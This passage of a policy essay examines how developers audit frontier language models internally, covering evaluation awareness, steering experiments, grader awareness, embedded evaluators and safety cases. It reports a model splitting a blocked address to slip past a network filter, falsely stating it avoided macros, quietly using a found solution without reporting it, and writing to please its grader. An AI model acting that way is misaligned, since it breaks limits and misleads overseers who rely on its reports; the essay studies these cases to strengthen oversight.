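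In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger identified a further limit of auditing games. They measure whether a tool can tell many different models apart, so they evaluate the tool and not anyone's understanding of a particular model. Suppose a developer's tool finds the planted flaw in 50 of 56 test models, but the developer can't make sense of half the tool's output on a new model. The tool's score stays the same, though the developer understands the new model poorly. Hubinger would accept the score as evidence that the tool is robust, but the developer would still have to show what the tool revealed about the model it wants to release.

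## Auditing an existing model and what stands in the way

An internal audit applies these tools to the model that a developer wants to release, where nobody knows in advance what the audit should find. Anthropic's system cards contain unusually detailed examples. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the first for which the company used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's features and circuits. Anthropic stated in October 2026, in the same roadmap update that retired one of its alignment goals, that all its recent cards included interpretability evidence.

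The auditor has to define the question, get access, choose tools, search the model, test any finding by intervention, and report what the audit did not cover. A mistake at any of these steps may not show in the final report.

### The question and the version of the model

Measured rates of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, depend on what is counted. In April 2026, Anthropic looked for it in automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos Preview, in which an AI investigator tries to draw out bad behaviour over many conversations. It found awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns and could not classify another 9.4%. About 29% of separate conversations contained awareness that the model did not express. More than half of the full investigations contained some awareness, possibly in part because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

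This model would therefore pass a rule that capped awareness at 10% of turns but fail one that capped it at 10% of conversations. The auditor should choose the unit and a comparison from ordinary use in advance. Anthropic made such a comparison with 465 transcripts of coding work inside the company, in which only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed awareness.

The measure can also change from one release to the next. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. On that measure, cheema reports 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The score rose between July and November, but the trend can't be extended back to Mythos Preview because its 7.6% was measured differently.

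Auditors who work for the developer can read a model's weights and activations, but the model they study is not always the one customers will use. Anthropic ran its internal analyses of Mythos Preview on several early versions and warned that the final model might behave differently. Auditors have reason to work on early versions, since the tools take time to build and training continues in the meantime. But a finding from an early version is weak evidence about the released model until someone repeats the main measurements on the final weights.

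### Choosing tools and searching

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It picked out features for a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour. At intervals during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged those where one of these features reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then read the most worrying groups.

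Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a much broader search. Probes ran on every transcript during most of post-training, and a Claude investigator with a natural language autoencoder examined the transcripts they flagged. In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter had blocked a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, and then it split the address into fragments to get it past the filter. For those fragments, the autoencoder's verbaliser produced descriptions of a trick to bypass the filter.

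Someone reading the command carefully might also have noticed the trick. The descriptions add some evidence that the model was evading the filter on purpose, but Anthropic cautions that they show only which concepts the model associates with its situation. Most of the striking examples in the card also rest on such descriptions, with no intervention to confirm them.

A search can also expose faults in training. Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering emptying them, a feature Anthropic had labelled as guilt over wrongdoing became active. The workaround was a valid solution, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral.

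The tools and judges in these audits are mostly Claude models themselves. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. The objection also applies to the Mythos 5 audit, in which Mythos 5 itself acted as the investigator in the conversations Anthropic used to measure evaluation awareness. Repeating part of the judging with another developer's model would be an inexpensive check.

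### Testing a finding by intervention

A pattern in a model's activations can accompany bad behaviour without causing it. Auditors test whether it is a cause by steering, which means adding or subtracting the pattern while the model runs.

Anthropic's study of destructive actions in an early version of Mythos Preview is a good example of how to audit an existing model. The researchers started with real coding sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue it many times, with and without steering. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration or caution had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the peaceful patterns were more active before destructive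 actions than before harmless ones, which is consistent with the steering results.

Results can be harder to interpret. In another session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code and searched a running program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't come up with the memory search and worked by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the search also became rarer, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the action and disapproval of it. An auditor who tried only suppression would conclude that the feature causes the search, while one who tried only amplification would conclude that it prevents it. Any such test should therefore include both suppression and amplification, each at several strengths.

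Steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the pattern's meaning. To estimate this effect, Anthropic steered Mythos 5 with patterns from irrelevant pairs of sentences about a train arriving at or leaving a station. In 200 audit scenarios, it also suppressed three patterns linked to being tested or observed. Suppressing one of them clearly reduced the model's talk of tests and increased its misaligned behaviour, while the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. But some of the irrelevant patterns changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable amount, so part of the increase may come from the disturbance.

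For Mythos Preview, by contrast, suppressing any of three such patterns had moderately increased misaligned behaviour. But Anthropic had used ten times the steering strength on that earlier model, with a different set of scenarios and a partly different set of patterns, so the contrast doesn't show that Mythos 5 is less sensitive to being tested.

### One finding in full: awareness of being graded

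During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another AI model, scores its attempts. Anthropic saw isolated signs that Mythos Preview was anticipating the grader. For example, when told to do a task without macros, the model used them anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. The verbaliser's output described this as a signal to potential checkers. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader had influenced Mythos Preview, but it did test this for Mythos 5.

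The researchers divided their coding tasks into those with a high risk and those with a low risk that a model could raise its score by exploiting the grader. From each transcript they took the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's own text and had the verbaliser describe them. A Claude judge then decided whether the model merely expected to be graded or was working out how to exploit the grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and the exploitative kind almost never appeared in the low-risk ones. Awareness in the high-risk tasks also increased during training.

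The model's outputs had given little warning of this, because they almost never mentioned the grader. Anthropic also ran a monitor that checked the model's chain of thought for references to nonexistent instructions. The monitor detected the increase during training but flagged far fewer episodes than the verbaliser did.

Since verbalisers produce false details, the researchers checked the result with probes. They built the probes by comparing the model's activations on "The Assistant is writing code" with its activations on longer versions that mentioned training and grading. The probe readings were higher in the high-risk tasks, and higher still on the transcripts that the verbaliser had marked. An attempt with sparse autoencoders failed, either because they had no feature for grader awareness or because the researchers could not recognise it.

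Anthropic subtracted the grading patterns while the model worked on high-risk tasks, gently enough that its writing barely suffered. The model then less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The reward for its behaviour also fell, most of all when the pattern subtracted was the one most specific to exploiting a grader. The solutions seemed to change little, though Anthropic did not measure this. The model had apparently learned to write partly for its grader. These habits are harmless, but the same mechanism could make careless work look careful.

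Anthropic could not fully explain the habits. Grader awareness was low in real use inside the company, so something about the training tasks triggers it. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the habits became less common but awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts also encourage them. The researchers also did not test whether learning to please a grader makes a model more willing to exploit rules in general. They describe an experiment that would steer the model towards grader awareness and look for more exploitative behaviour, but they do not report running it.

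This finding is stronger than most internal findings because two kinds of reading agreed and an intervention changed the behaviour. Anthropic concludes that the finding is no cause for concern about the model's alignment, but that developers should monitor grader awareness. That conclusion is reasonable for the version studied, but that version differed from the released Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the differences could significantly change the results.

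### Reporting what the audit did not cover

An audit that finds no problems means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the auditors searched. The audit report should list the concepts they searched for, the share of transcripts and tokens they read, the version of the model, and the tools that failed. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its sparse autoencoders failed. Its August 2026 risk report also lists the possibility that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than the company expects.

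The reports still have gaps. Cheema could not tell how common evaluation awareness was in the audits of Mythos 5.2, even with a headline figure, because the wording was confusing and the results were incomplete. A regulator could avoid this by requiring a short standard statement of coverage.

### What other organisations publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI have published work that is relevant to such audits but mainly about other questions. Pachocki's experiments at OpenAI concern how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind's account of its pragmatic approach describes how its interpretability team chooses research problems and is not an audit of a particular model.

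UK AISI describes a monitor that looks for cheating in its tests. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it misses by testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand. It presents the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The monitor doesn't analyse activations, but internal audits could adopt the same method. Anthropic checks its internal readings largely by comparing them with one another, which can't reveal the cases that all of them miss.

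Release documents also differ in how much they disclose. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card stingy beside Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz describes Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, as a brief overview that withholds many test results. A developer that publishes a short card may have done more internal analysis than it discloses, but outsiders can't give it credit for work they can't see.

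### What stands in the way

Even good tools capture only part of what happens inside a model. Natural language autoencoders, for example, miss 20–40% of the variation in activations, and the missing part can be important. Anthropic's sparse autoencoders produced no evidence of grader awareness in Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, but its verbalisers detected it in both, so a developer with only sparse autoencoders would not have reported it.

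Auditors also find mainly what they think to look for. In one Mythos 5 transcript, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and didn't mention this in its report. Anthropic was lucky that an unrelated probe, one for boredom, flagged the transcript, and no audit can rely on such luck. Anthropic also gave one problem too little weight in its assessments until incidents during cybersecurity tests exposed it. A corrected version of the Mythos 5 card from June 2026 rated the risk from misalignment as very low. On 1 September, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating to low, citing increased uncertainty after those incidents.

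Auditors sample a transcript's activations because reading them all would cost too much. Suppose a transcript has 100,000 tokens and a verbaliser needs 100 tokens to describe each token's activation at one layer. A full reading would take 10 million tokens. At $40 per million, Anthropic's price for Mythos 5.2 output, that would cost $400. Reading a sample of 300 transcript tokens would cost $1.20. The developer's own costs will differ from its prices, but a full reading would still cost about 333 times as much as the sample.

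Sampling works well for thoughts that recur often. When Mythos Preview deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, the verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens. A random sample of 50 tokens would miss a signal this common only 0.5% of the time. If the signal appeared at 1% of tokens, a sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time and a sample of 300 about 5%. If it appeared at only five tokens in 100,000, even a sample of 300 would miss it more than 98% of the time. These figures assume that the verbaliser makes no errors.

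Release schedules leave little time for auditing. The system card for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026. Between then and 9 November, cards followed for Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, an average of one every 33 days. The first two were 12 days apart. An audit may take longer than these intervals because work on different models overlaps, but the staff are then dealing with several models at once.

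This pressure showed in April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. According to the technology site allthings.how, suppressing the model's representations of being tested had increased its deceptive behaviour more than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the matter before release. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft of the alignment assessment, noted that the company had assembled it under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness remained open. A requirement to understand a model achieves little if the developer can release the model before explaining its most worrying internal result.

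New models also need new tools. A sparse autoencoder is trained on one layer of one version of a model, and Anthropic trained the verbaliser for Mythos Preview from an earlier version of that model. The effect of individual features on behaviour often changed even during Mythos Preview's post-training, so an error rate measured on one model is only a starting estimate for the next. Training can also make a model's internals harder to read.

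Evaluation awareness affects the audit as well as the output tests, because auditors search transcripts that mostly come from tests. Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5 with probes, a verbaliser, and by asking the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three measures distinguished tests from real coding sessions and rose when a scenario looked more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with each other. For tests built from real coding sessions, the probe scores were similar to those for real use and the other two measures were markedly higher, so a developer who reported only the probe scores could claim to have solved the problem of evaluation awareness.

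More realistic tests may not be enough. In one of Anthropic's most suspicious scenarios, the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to undermine its sandbox's security. If the model would also suspect a test on finding such a note in real life, its suspicion during the audit does little harm, because the audit still matches reality; otherwise, the audit is misleading. Anthropic can't tell which is true, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

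### What outsiders can check

Everything so far depends on the developer auditing itself. How much of it an outsider can verify depends on access.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the claims are clear, consistent and specific | All the results |
| Inputs and outputs, including visible reasoning | What the model can do, and what bad behaviour they can provoke | Every claim about the model's internals |
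| Weights and activations | Probes, ablations and steering, with their own controls | How training produced what they find |
| Training data and checkpoints as well | When a trait appeared and which examples may have encouraged it | Whether the records are complete |

People who have only a model's documentation can judge the reporting but not the model itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, therefore set out to assess transparency and verifiability by comparing the card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google.

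Evaluators with access to a model's inputs and outputs can run real tests, but the results can be inconclusive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for 10 business days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. This information is useful for judging capabilities, but METR couldn't use it to repeat an internal measurement.

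The limits are tighter for alignment. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. UK AISI's tests of the same model, which IAPS cites, help explain why. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so an outsider who reads only the text would miss nearly all of it.

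Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so that they can run steering experiments like those Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview. Evaluators could then repeat the Mythos 5 experiment with a larger number of irrelevant patterns to find out how much of the effect came from steering itself. They could also train their own probes, which would be harder for the developer to anticipate. The developer would not have to hand over the weights, because evaluators could work on its systems under supervision.

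White-box access doesn't reveal where a behaviour came from. Anthropic largely failed to explain Mythos Preview's overly aggressive actions through changes in the model's features during post-training. It had more success with a plain text search of the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* mentions another case where the training data mattered, in which Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language. An outsider with only the weights could have read the verbaliser's descriptions but could not have checked them against the training data.

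Anthropic could see that grader awareness had grown during training because it had checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved along the way. A single finished model could not have shown this. A regulator who wants an explanation of a serious failure should therefore require developers to keep checkpoints and training records and to let an outside evaluator search them.

### Embedded evaluators

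In September 2026 Anthropic made a commitment that could provide much of this access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

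Under the terms Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

Little has been published since then. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on who should fund such evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, published an assessment in early November of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives METR's estimate as about 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. METR says it used much more internal information for this assessment than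 for its summary on Mythos 5.2, which relied on access to the model through its ordinary programming interface (API) and some details from Anthropic. This is an increase in access to the company, but a study of research speed does not test what probes or steering experiments have shown about a model.

The Mythos 5.2 summary also shows how evaluators depend on the company they evaluate. METR worked without payment on an early version of the model and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Nothing suggests that Anthropic abused this arrangement, but readers can't see what changed between the draft and the published version. A rule could require the evaluator to keep the draft and show it to the regulator.

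Critics doubt that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join staff for Friday drinks find it harder to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" and expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Rotating the evaluators and letting someone outside the company rule on disputed redactions would reduce both risks, but rotated evaluators would know the company less well.

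The model may also treat insiders differently. Krywko reports research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which changed the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same. Models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the user. An embedded evaluator using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, and should repeat important tests under other identities.

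Finding enough capable evaluators may be harder than getting companies to admit them. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. For an internal audit, that means people who can train a sparse autoencoder on a frontier model, design controls for a steering experiment and recognise when a verbaliser's output is made up. A regulator that requires outside confirmation of internal findings will have to ensure that such people exist outside the companies and have the computing power to do the work.

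## Turning the findings into a release decision

Even a well-confirmed finding rarely settles whether a model is fit for release. When Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had learned to write partly for its grader, it judged that this was not a cause for concern. A stricter reader could have used the same evidence to argue for delay, because there is no agreed rule for which results should count against release.

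A regulator can limit this freedom by setting a pass mark, a number that the model or the audit must reach. Alternatively, it can ask the developer for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Pass marks

A pass mark could apply to the model, such as no more than one sabotaged task in a thousand, or to the audit, such as finding at least 90% of planted flaws. With a fixed pass mark, developers know in advance what they have to achieve, and every company faces the same standard. A regulator with few staff can check the result, and a developer who misses the mark can't easily explain the failure away.

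Thresholds are easier to defend for capabilities than for understanding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, lists capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but if an audit finds no hidden flaw, the model may be sound or the tools may be too poor to detect the flaw.

A developer can also meet a pass mark by changing the test. On AuditBench, for instance, a developer could more than double its score by testing its tools only on the easiest type of model. It could also repeat an audit until the result was clean, or train the model against the probe that produces the score. And a pass mark covers only what its drafters thought of, so a model could meet every limit while the audit turned up something alarming that the rule doesn't mention.

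### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case should give a compelling and defensible argument about a system from its development until after its deployment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for applying them to advanced AI. The simplest of its four kinds of argument is that the system is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, and capability tests may be enough to support it. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to argue that the model wouldn't choose to cause it or that others would stop it, and evidence from inside the model becomes more useful.

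In a safety case, this evidence has to support a stated claim. For the invented coding agent discussed earlier, the main claim might be that it sabotages no more than one task in a thousand. That claim would rest on three smaller ones: that the agent committed no sabotage in 3,000 trials in which its suspicion of being tested was suppressed, that the suppression worked, and that the trials resembled real use. If someone later shows that the probe used to check the suppression is unreliable, everyone can see which part of the argument has failed. A safety case can also handle a surprising finding, because the developer has to explain why the main claim still holds.

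The developer chooses the claims, however, and can make them narrow enough to defend easily. "We found no evidence of sabotage in our tests" is a much weaker claim than "the model will not sabotage its users' work", but a hurried reader may think they mean the same thing. A developer can also omit unfavourable evidence, hide a weak step in a long document, or keep revising the argument until it supports release.

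Safety cases also take a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and produced 60 pages covering nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. A developer that releases a new model every month or so has to reuse most of its argument from one model to the next, and a reviewer should check that each reused premise still holds.

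The pilot also showed that a planned safety argument may not fit a real model. Researchers had expected to argue separately from capability, alignment and control. Bowman reports that this approach was inadequate for current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. UK AISI does not think it is possible yet to build full safety cases for risks such as loss of control from significantly more advanced models.

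### What a clean audit is worth

An invented example shows how much a pass mark can leave undecided. Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. The audit finds 90% of such flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound models.

Out of 1,000 models like this, 100 have the flaw. The audit flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 sound models. It clears the other 865, of which 10, or about 1.2%, have the flaw. Two thirds of the 135 flagged models have the flaw, so developers should investigate an alarm before acting on it.

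The general formula is

P(flaw after a clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

Here p is the chance of a flaw before the audit, d is the share of flaws that the audit finds, and a is the false alarm rate.

The 90% detection rate would normally be measured on planted flaws, and work by Karvonen and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such rates hold for natural ones. If the audit finds natural flaws only half the time, it misses 50 of the 100 flawed models. The chance of a flaw after a clean audit is then 50 in 905, or about 5.5%, nearly five times as high as with 90% detection.

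The 90% may also come from very few tests. If investigators found 18 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 68% to 99%. The chance of a flaw after a clean audit could be from 0.1% to 3.6%, even if natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

The table shows the chance that remains after a clean audit, with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%.

| Share of flaws the audit finds | 1% chance beforehand | 10% chance beforehand | 30% chance beforehand |
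|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 68% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 18.4% |

Suppose a regulator allows release only if the chance that a model has a flaw after the audit is 2% or less. If that chance was 10% beforehand, the audit has to find at least 83% of flaws. An audit that finds 18 out of 20 scores 90%, but the low end of its interval is only 68%, so a rule should apply to the low end. By that standard, 90 out of 100 falls just short, at about 82%, and a perfect 20 out of 20 barely passes. The rule should also specify how many different flaws the tests must include, because several versions of one flaw are not independent tests. AuditBench's 56 models, for example, contain only 14 hidden behaviours.

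More test models would narrow the interval but would not show whether the rate applies to natural flaws. An audit could find 990 of 1,000 planted flaws and still miss half of the natural ones.

The starting figure of 10% is even harder to establish, since nobody has counted the frontier models with serious hidden flaws. If the audit finds half of all flaws, a developer who persuades the regulator to start from 1% instead of 10% reduces the final figure from 5.5% to 0.5% without improving the audit. The regulator should set the starting figure itself, or require the result to be calculated for several starting figures.

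A clean audit result is weaker evidence if the developer can repeat the audit and report only a clean result. Suppose a developer audits the same model up to three times. If each audit misses flaws independently, a flawed model has a 27% chance of at least one clean result, and the chance that a model reported as clean has the flaw rises from 1.2% to 2.9%. Developers should therefore have to report every audit they ran.

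A limit on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. A company that releases eleven models a year, each with a 1.2% chance of a serious flaw, has about a 12% chance of releasing at least one flawed model, assuming the chances are independent. They may not be independent, because models from one company share much of their training.

A single pass mark for "understanding" would hide all these assumptions, but numerical limits are still useful within a safety case. The regulator can set minimum detection rates and numbers of trials in advance. The developer then has to argue for the claims that nobody can measure directly, such as the claim that the tools should work on natural flaws.

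### The interpretability case of 2024

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), written by Roger Grosse and published by Anthropic, is an early outline of a safety case based on a model's internals. ASL-4 was Anthropic's label for models that might, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or carry out AI research on their own. An early version of the company's scaling policy had suggested that developers of more dangerous models might need interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to take certain catastrophic actions. Grosse worked out how such an argument might go, presenting his sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy.

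The interpretability sketch addressed the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Developers would use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find features linked to deception or harmful plans, then monitor those features while the model was in use. They would also steer features to test whether the model behaved differently when its internal state indicated that it was deployed. To check the tools, one team would build misaligned models for another team to detect. Developers would have to avoid training on the features the argument depended on.

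The sketch classed some features, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, as "high concern". If these became active more than a handful of times in use, inside or outside the company, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one. This rule gave the wider argument a rough numerical limit and set out in advance what evidence would reverse the decision to deploy.

The argument works only if the model can't commit sabotage without activating one of the monitored features. Ablation can show that a feature contributed to sabotage in a test model, but another model might commit sabotage through features nobody has identified.

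*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* pointed out that finding the right features is also difficult. A feature of high concern must almost never be active in ordinary use, or the developer would have to withdraw the model at once. But sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in the data they process, so researchers would have to look elsewhere, for instance in transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write, or in the model before its safety training. They would then have to assume that the feature would also become active when the finished model really attempted sabotage. Goldowsky-Dill thought that researchers could gather enough evidence to show this was likely, but would find it hard to be highly confident.

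Features that are worrying only in some contexts are easier to study. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a dishonest car salesman. Researchers could use such cases to find a feature for deception, then test whether it is also active when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. Someone who had apparently worked on the sketch agreed in a reply that finding features of high concern was an open problem, and suggested combining features so that an alarm would go off only if there were signs of harmful intent and no sign that the model was attributing the thoughts to a fictional character.

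Grosse acknowledged that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Later experience supports that caution, because a safety case based only on autoencoder features would have missed the grader awareness in Mythos 5.

### What OpenAI's safety cases ask of a model's internals

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

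According to 卜's summary of the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation covers alignment training, containment of the model and live monitoring. The developer should also track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's short description of that document lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Neither this description nor 卜's summary mentions interpretability as a condition for release.

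OpenAI uses evidence from activations to monitor its models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. A safety case could cite this monitor as evidence that someone would notice and stop misbehaviour. The developer would need to show how often the monitor misses misbehaviour, but would not need to explain why the model misbehaves. This argument requires much less from interpretability than Grosse's sketch did, and an evaluator can test it more easily.

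The September guidelines come closer to requiring an explanation after a serious incident. According to 卜, researchers must look for the root cause in the training process, using targeted ablation or resampling experiments. Since the subject is training, "ablation" here probably means leaving out part of the training, not disabling part of a finished model. The requirement would help OpenAI learn from failures it has noticed, but it would not reveal flaws that have not yet caused a failure.

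### Anthropic's public goal and its retirement

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and made the use of interpretability a public goal. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) preserves the wording of this goal, which had a target date of 1 October 2026. It was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. One part concerned keeping the constitution up to date and checking training data against it, and the other concerned alignment assessments, which study the model's patterns of behaviour.

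Anthropic said these assessments would use interpretability and other techniques. It would aim to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which matches the fairly modest requirement that internal evidence add to output tests. It also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running its assessments on deliberately misaligned models. It would complete an assessment before publicly deploying any model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report.

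Anthropic was highly confident that it could achieve the parts of the goal that did not involve interpretability, but only moderately confident about the parts that did. It warned that there might not be enough time before release to apply interpretability techniques to new frontier models. A revision in July kept the confidence levels and the warning, and changed only the deadline for updating the public Constitution.

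On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It said it had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and that its automated assessment measured every model it covered against that document. Interpretability had become an important part of the assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it. Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". A check of a representative sample of training data had found nothing that existing reviews were missing, so the company no longer ran it routinely.

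Anthropic's clearest admitted shortfall was therefore in testing the alignment arguments. It reported that the interpretability evidence appeared in the system cards, but the goal was for that evidence to add something to behavioural methods. Anthropic did not say in the update whether the evidence did so, or whether it finished the interpretability work on each model before release.

An outsider could have graded parts of this goal, such as whether a system card contains interpretability evidence or whether the Constitution is public. An outsider could also argue that Anthropic met the standard at least once, because internal evidence revealed grader awareness in Mythos 5 that was almost never explicit in the model's outputs. But the goal didn't specify how much additional evidence would be "meaningful", or whether every model needed it. It also depends on a comparison with what Anthropic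 would have concluded about each model from behaviour alone, which an outsider can't know.

Another goal in the same archive was much easier to grade. Anthropic had said it would develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or exceeded the combined abilities of the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. It later compared the two on 8 questions across 3 generations of safeguards. The internal method beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's scoring, but they can tell what result would have counted as failure.

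An interpretability goal could use a similar comparison. Before each release, one team would judge the model from its outputs alone, and a second team would judge it from the same outputs and evidence about its internals. The developer would publish both verdicts, explain any difference, and report whether later tests supported the second team's verdict where the two differed. This would show whether interpretability had changed the decision, although the developer might need several releases to learn whether the changes were right.

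Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic retired the goal because it was too hard or because it thought it was the wrong one. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. It said it retired this goal to allow time to consider which goals would be most effective for alignment, and for now it has committed only to keeping the public Constitution up to date. In the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027, but no goal with its own deadline now corresponds to that expectation.

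Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the goal's original wording and admitting that it fell short. But the company itself set the goal, judged the result and retired the goal after its deadline, so a regulator could not have relied on it as a condition for release.

### Verification Coverage

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue that permission to use a model should not depend on understanding its internals. They argue that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how their minds work, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They also want authorities to approve particular uses rather than whole models, because a model's abilities vary greatly between similar tasks. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but those who used it for one complex managerial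 task were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

Their alternative, Verification Coverage, is a report on six components of a deployment.

| Component | What the report asks |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose? |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and changes after release? |
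| Accountability clarity | Is a named person or organisation responsible? |
| Contestability | Can affected people obtain reasons and appeal? |
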